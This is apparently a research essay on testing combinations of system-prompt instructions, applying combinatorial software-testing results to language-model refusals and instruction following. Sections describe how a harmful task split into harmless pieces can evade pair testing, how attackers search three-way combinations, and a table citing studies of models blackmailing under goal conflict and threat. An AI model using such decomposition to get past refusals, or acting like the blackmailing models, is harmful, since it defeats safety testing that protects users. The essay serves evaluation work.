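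According to PolitiFact, xAI had also updated Grok's public system prompt days earlier, over the July 4 weekend, telling it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. These lines are separate from the three that xAI blamed, according to a copy of The Verge's report *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown*. If they were still in the prompt on July 8, they may have made the three outdated lines more harmful. Testing that would double the number of conditions to 32.

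Each condition would also need many replies. If 1% of replies were hateful, more than a third of 100-reply samples would contain none, but a bot that answers the public all day would still produce hateful replies regularly.

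## Whether the results show a low interaction order

A complete test of the lines that may have caused the Grok incident would need up to 32 conditions. A system prompt with 20 instructions, each present or absent, would need about a million. Software testers have the same problem with settings. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) found in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* that one or two settings triggered most of the faults they reviewed and that none needed more than six. If instructions behaved the same way, operators could test only small groups of them.

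### How many settings it takes to break software

Kuhn and colleagues counted how many conditions had to hold at once for each fault to cause a failure. The count is two for a microwave oven that fails only at high power with the timer at 20 minutes. They did this for 329 error reports from a NASA system that collects and stores scientific data, then compared the results with those for other software. *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing* (Kuhn and Reilly, 2002) had already covered 194 bugs in the Mozilla web browser and 171 in the Apache web server.

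The table shows the share of faults that needed at most a given number of conditions to occur. The NASA percentages for one to three conditions come from *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

| Conditions needed | Browser | Server | NASA system |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 29% | 42% | 67% |
| Two or fewer | 76% | 70% | 93% |
| Three or fewer | 95% | 89% | 98% |
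| Six or fewer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Medical device failures involved even fewer conditions. Of 109 recalls with enough information to count the conditions, only three involved more than two, and the most complex involved four.

NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule. It doesn't recommend testing only pairs, because that may miss 10% to 40% or more of a system's bugs.

Testing small groups of settings takes few tests, because each test gives every setting a value and so covers many pairs and trios at once. A covering array is a list of tests that includes every combination of values for any two settings (or three, or more). With 34 on-or-off settings, 33 tests cover every combination of three, while testing every combination of all 34 would take 17 billion. The same 33 tests would work for 20 instructions if the tester ignored the other 14 settings. They would trigger every failure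 that needs at most three conditions, provided the failure occurs whenever those conditions hold.

That last requirement is a problem for language models, because the same prompt can produce different answers. If a combination causes a harmful answer in 5% of runs, a test that runs the combination once will miss that answer 19 times out of 20.

The limit of six is also uncertain. Bug databases contain only bugs that somebody found, and Kuhn and Reilly note that bugs with fewer conditions may have been easier to find. Some reports may also list settings that had nothing to do with the failure, which would make the number of conditions too high.

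In *Better Safe Than Sorry! Automated Identification of Functionality-Breaking Security-Configuration Rules*, Stöckle, Sammereier and colleagues (2023) looked for the rules in a 500-rule security guide that stop a computer's normal functions from working. Nobody had measured how many such rules interact, so they assumed a maximum of six, based on the software studies, and called this a strong assumption. The assumption would be even stronger for instructions written in ordinary language.

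### Writing the order as a sum

For instructions, the interaction order has an exact definition. Let xᵢ be 1 if instruction i is in the prompt and 0 if it isn't, and let L be the log-odds of a behavior, such as refusing a fixed set of requests. As long as no rate is exactly 0% or 100%, the results for all combinations fit the sum

L = β₀ + Σ βᵢxᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + Σ βᵢⱼₖxᵢxⱼxₖ + …

Here β₀ is the log-odds with no instructions, βᵢ is the change when instruction i is added alone, and βᵢⱼ is what instructions i and j together add beyond their separate effects. Larger groups have terms defined the same way, up to the group of all the instructions. The interaction order is the size of the largest group whose term isn't zero.

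In the earlier invented example of a persona and a framing, β₀ is 2.94 and the single terms are −0.75 and −1.21. If the model refuses 73% of harmful requests when given both, the pair term is zero and the interaction order is one. If it refuses 40%, the pair term is about −1.4 and the order is two.

Each term comes from adding and subtracting measured values. Writing L₁₂ for the log-odds with instructions 1 and 2 present, and L₀ for none, the pair and triple terms are

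β₁₂ = L₁₂ − L₁ − L₂ + L₀

β₁₂₃ = L₁₂₃ − L₁₂ − L₁₃ − L₂₃ + L₁ + L₂ + L₃ − L₀

With 20 instructions, the sum has 1,048,576 terms, one for each combination of instructions. These include 20 single terms, 190 pair terms, 1,140 triple terms and 4,845 terms for groups of four. If the interaction order is at most two, 211 terms are enough, including the baseline. If it is at most three, 1,351 are enough.

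The same sum works with percentages instead of log-odds, but the interaction order may differ, and it may also differ from the number of conditions that Kuhn and colleagues counted. Suppose instructions 1 and 2 always cause a failure together, instructions 3 and 4 do too, and nothing else causes one. Testing every pair finds both problems. But when all four instructions are present, adding the two pair effects predicts a failure rate of 200%, so the sum needs a four-way term of −100 percentage points to correct it. Testing small groups can therefore reveal every cause of failure and still not provide enough information to predict failure rates by addition.

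### How many answers a measurement takes

Interactions among larger groups of instructions are also harder to measure. A rate near 50%, estimated from a hundred independent answers, has a standard error of 5 percentage points. A pair interaction combines four such rates, which doubles the standard error to 10 points. A triple interaction combines eight, which raises it to 14 points.

| Quantity | Rates combined | Standard error with 100 answers per prompt | Total answers for a standard error of 2 points |
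|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of one instruction | 2 | 7 points | 2,500 |
| Pair interaction | 4 | 10 points | 10,000 |
| Triple interaction | 8 | 14 points | 40,000 |
| Five-way interaction | 32 | 28 points | 640,000 |

The total number of answers needed to detect an interaction of a given size quadruples with each added instruction, because the experiment needs twice as many prompts and twice as many answers to each. With a hundred answers per prompt, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a pair interaction of about 28 percentage points at the usual 5% significance level. A triple interaction must be about 40 points to have the same chance of being detected.

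Testing many groups produces false positives. If none of the 190 pairs or 1,140 triples interacted, about 10 pairs and 57 triples would still pass a 5% significance test by chance. A stricter threshold would reduce these errors but require even larger samples.

Refusal rates near 100% make interactions easier to measure in percentage points but harder to measure in log-odds. At a 99% refusal rate, with a hundred answers per condition, the standard error of a pairwise interaction is only 2 percentage points. In log-odds, it is also about 2, or a factor of about seven in the odds. An experiment of this size could therefore miss an interaction that makes harmful answers several times as likely as the separate effects predict.

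### Four factors in a coding agent's files

Few experiments on instructions have varied more than two factors at a time. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) is an exception. Coding agents read files of standing instructions before they work on a software project. McMillan told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to begin every new or modified function with the comment "// @tracked", and a program checked whether it did.

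McMillan varied the length of the main file from 25 to 500 lines, the position of the instruction within it, the arrangement of files, and whether a second file contradicted the instruction. A full factorial experiment would have had 120 conditions, but he ran 24, including one with no instruction file, usually with 50 sessions each. The whole study, including checks on other models and a second project, covered 1,650 sessions and 16,050 functions.

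None of the four factors had a detectable effect. In the main tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent added the comment to 60–68% of functions at every file length, position and arrangement. It did so 63.7% of the time without the contradictory instruction and 64.1% with it.

Four factors form six pairs, and McMillan tested three of them for interaction on the log-odds scale:

| Pair of factors | p-value |
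|---|---|
| File length and position | 0.81 |
| File length and arrangement of files | 0.67 |
| Contradiction and position | 0.13 |

His original plan included a four-way interaction, but the 24 conditions don't contain the combinations needed to estimate it.

These results are weak evidence against interaction. The four conditions that tested contradiction and position contained 2,044 functions. If the functions were independent, the standard error of the interaction would be about 4 points, but it is probably larger because functions written in the same session resemble each other. The study could easily have missed an interaction of 8 points. McMillan's strongest evidence of no effect, which comes from a Bayesian analysis, concerns the separate effects of file length and contradiction, not the interactions.

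The experiment also provides little evidence about stacks of instructions. Three of its factors concern an instruction's position and the amount of text around it. Only the contradiction adds a specific second instruction that bears on the first.

McMillan did find a strong interaction that he hadn't planned to test. The agent became less likely to add the comment as a session went on, but the decline depended on the task. Each additional function it wrote lowered the odds of a comment by 17% when it was building an analytics page and by 4.5% when it was reorganizing a sidebar. The odds showed no detectable overall trend when it was adding a login system. So whether the agent followed one simple instruction depended jointly on the task and on how much code it had already written.

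### What the experiments could estimate

The table lists experiments in which researchers crossed instructions or similar factors, or nearly did. "Highest order" is the largest group of factors whose interaction can be estimated from the published conditions.

| Study | Factors | Highest order | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anand and Chattaraj | 22 instructions, in all 231 pairs | 2 | Product rule | 23 to 34 behavioral conflicts per model, and more synergies |
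| Qi and colleagues | Five constraints, separately and all together | 1 | Product rule | Less damage together than predicted |
| Phishing benchmark | System prompt and user prompt | 2 | Any | Crossover in both models |
| Chen and colleagues | Answer options and a request to explain | 2 | Points and log-odds | Near zero in points, large in log-odds |
| Zhong and Li | Two changes to internal activity | 2 | Points and log-odds | Large in Llama, near zero in Qwen |
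| Anthropic | Goal conflict and threat, one condition missing | 1 | Points | Can't be determined |
| *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* | Goal conflict and threat | 2 | Points | 27 and 18 points in two models, unclear in a third |
| Ruan and colleagues | Long-term goal and pressure | 2 | Points and log-odds | Roughly additive |
| Fu and colleagues | Reasoning effort and prompt length | 2 | Points and log-odds | Effort helps more in long prompts |
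| McMillan | Four features of instruction files | 2, for three pairs | Log-odds | None detected |

None of these experiments can estimate an interaction among three factors. They therefore can't show that the interaction order is low, because an experiment with two factors can't be used to detect an order above two.

The crossover in the phishing experiment rules out an interaction order of one for those two models and prompts, whatever scale is used. The experiments therefore show that the order is at least two for some behaviors, but they don't establish an upper limit for any behavior.

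Qi and colleagues come closest to testing a group larger than a pair, because they measure five constraints together. The gap between their result and the product rule's prediction could come from interactions in pairs, in larger groups or in both. Separating these would require testing all 26 combinations of two or more constraints, and they tested only all five together.

### Evidence that small groups may be enough

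Harada and colleagues predicted joint success well from the number of instructions alone, which is indirect evidence for a low interaction order. Their regression is equivalent to the sum above with the same term for every instruction and no interactions, so its accuracy might support an order of one.

However, they predicted averages over many random lists. The average for lists of k instructions includes roughly k average single terms and k(k−1)/2 average pair terms. If some pairs work badly together and others work unusually well, the pair terms can cancel in the average even when each one is large. Anand and Chattaraj found both conflicts and synergies, so such cancellation is plausible. A regression on the number of instructions can therefore be accurate even if particular lists have strong interactions.

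More direct support comes from image and text classifiers, models that assign inputs to categories. In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) measured how accurate such models remained after changes to their input, such as blurring an image or changing its brightness. They tested the changes separately and in pairs, then trained a second model on those results to predict accuracy under three or four changes at once. Across five tasks, the overall error was below 7%, and the method reduced computation by 60% to 80%.

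Researchers could run the same kind of test on instructions by measuring all singles and pairs, then predicting trios they hadn't yet run. But even if the average error were small, some trios could be far from their predictions. Arif and colleagues also suggest that if each pair in a trio acts independently, the trio probably does too. This is plausible for blur and brightness, which both degrade an image, but researchers would still need to test whether three instructions can interact when no two of them do.

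Research on how models use their input also suggests a low interaction order. *ProxySPEX* (2025) cites work showing that transformers, the networks behind most language models, have sparse and low-degree structure, meaning that few of the possible terms matter and those that do have a low interaction order. *SPEX* (2025) uses these properties to estimate which parts of an input, such as words, interact to produce a model's output. It can handle about 1,000 parts, which is too many to test every combination.

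If a model's response to instructions were both sparse and low-order, a tester could estimate the important terms from far fewer prompts than there are pairs and trios. But removing words from a text is different from removing whole instructions from a system prompt, and a method designed to find sparse structure can't by itself show that all behavior is sparse. Sparse structure can also be high-order. If only one group of five instructions has an effect, the structure is as sparse as possible, but its order is five.

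### What pair tests can miss

Some interactions among larger groups of ordinary instructions follow from arithmetic, like the earlier conflict among three limits on length. Suppose one instruction limits an answer to 100 words and four others each require a different section of at least 30 words. Any four of these five instructions are compatible, because three sections can fit in 90 words, but no answer can follow all five, because four sections need at least 120. A model that complies whenever possible would pass every test of one to four instructions and fail the only test of five.

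A harmful task can have the same structure if someone divides it into harmless parts. Suppose a harmful objective has five parts, and a model gives a harmful answer only when its prompt contains all five. The table shows what tests of each size would find.

| Pieces in the prompt | Possible combinations | Combinations with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 |
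| 3 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |

A tester who ran all ten pairs would find no effect, no matter how many answers they collected for each pair. Every term in the sum is zero except the five-way term, which is 100 percentage points.

Even someone who had tested all 32 combinations could miss the problem if they looked only at the average fit. The best formula with only single and pair terms would have a root-mean-square error of 12.5 points, but for the prompt with all five pieces, it would predict a harmful answer 50% of the time instead of 100%.

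Nobody has measured such a case with five pieces. Fu and colleagues split harmful objectives into two to four pieces, but they didn't test prompts with pieces missing. In a real task, four of the five pieces might already reveal most of the plan.

The interaction order depends on the scale here too. If each piece raised the log-odds by 9.2 from a baseline rate of about one in 10¹⁸, the rate would be 1% with four pieces and 99% with five, yet the order in log-odds would be one. No experiment could confirm a baseline that low. When a behavior jumps from almost never to almost always, its order in log-odds may therefore be impossible to determine, but tests that combine only two pieces would still miss the jump.

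Testing pairs inside longer prompts is much safer than testing them alone. If a tester includes each of 20 instructions in a prompt with an independent 50% chance, the prompt has a 1 in 32 chance of containing any given group of five. With 33 such prompts, there is a 65% chance that at least one contains the group. The operator's full prompt should be one of the tests, since it contains every group that users will encounter.

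A test of the full prompt can also miss a problem. NIST describes a small program with an error that should appear whenever settings c and d are both on. If a and b are also on, the program finishes before reaching the error, so a test with every setting on passes. Similarly, a safety rule that makes a model decline nearly everything could hide a dangerous combination of instructions until someone removes the rule.

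Interactions between pairs of instructions can alone produce errors as large as those Harada and colleagues found when predicting results for long lists from short ones, so these errors are not evidence that larger groups interact. For example, if a model's log-odds of following every instruction start at 3, and each instruction subtracts 0.3 and each pair another 0.05, its joint success rate is 94% with one instruction, 73% with five and 10% with ten. A straight line fitted to the log-odds for one to five instructions predicts 25% at ten, which is 16 percentage points too high. When Harada and colleagues fitted their regression to lists of up to five instructions, the average error at ten was 15 points.

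Elder and colleagues found a weaker link between pair conflicts and compliance in lists of ten instructions, but this result is equally ambiguous. One could test for its cause by predicting compliance on specific long lists from the measured effects of single instructions and pairs, then checking whether the predictions are wrong for the same lists when the model generates new answers. If they were also wrong for other prompts containing the same three instructions, that would be much better evidence of a three-way interaction than a poor average fit.

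### Why results on formats may not transfer to refusals

Much of the detailed evidence on combined instructions concerns formatting, because programs can easily check it. Even if experiments showed that formatting instructions interact only in pairs, the effects of combined instructions on refusals might not follow the same pattern.

Format instructions often interfere because the texts they require are incompatible. For example, a response that must be valid JSON can't also contain a free-standing heading. A model can keep a persona and still refuse a harmful request, so when a persona lowers refusals, the cause is how the model responds to the persona. We can't tell from a list of format conflicts which personas will have this effect.

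Format studies also score each instruction separately as pass or fail, whereas refusal is a single outcome that every instruction in the prompt can make more or less likely. Two instructions can therefore push the model toward the same refusal threshold even if they never compete for space in the answer.

The request is also a factor. A safety rule should change the answers to some requests and not others, whereas a 50-word limit means much the same for most questions. If a persona and a format together lower refusals for only one kind of harmful request, three factors interact, though only two are in the system prompt. According to xAI, the Grok incident involved a similar interaction between one instruction and the input, in which the line about matching tone did harm when the thread was hateful. A test that averages over all requests could miss such an effect.

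Redundancy in the internal features behind refusal is another reason for caution. In two small models, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025, *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*) found redundant features that contribute to refusal, some of which became active only after the researchers suppressed others. Weakening one such feature may therefore change nothing until the others are weakened too. It is unknown whether ordinary instructions ever weaken features in this way, but if they did, tests of one or two instructions could find no effect even when a larger combination would have a big effect.

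Bug databases mostly record failures that people ran into while developing or using software, whereas attackers search for combinations of instructions that work. If an operator has tested every pair, an attacker can try combinations of three, and needs only one to succeed. The average behavior of randomly chosen instructions is a poor predictor of what an attacker will find.

Finally, the order of events may matter as much as the combination. Kuhn and colleagues warn that their approach may work less well for software whose failures depend on sequences of events. An agent reads files, uses tools and receives new messages as it works, so the context can change at each step even when the instructions don't. In McMillan's experiment, the instruction to add a comment stayed the same, yet in half of the sessions with an omission, the first one occurred within the first four functions.
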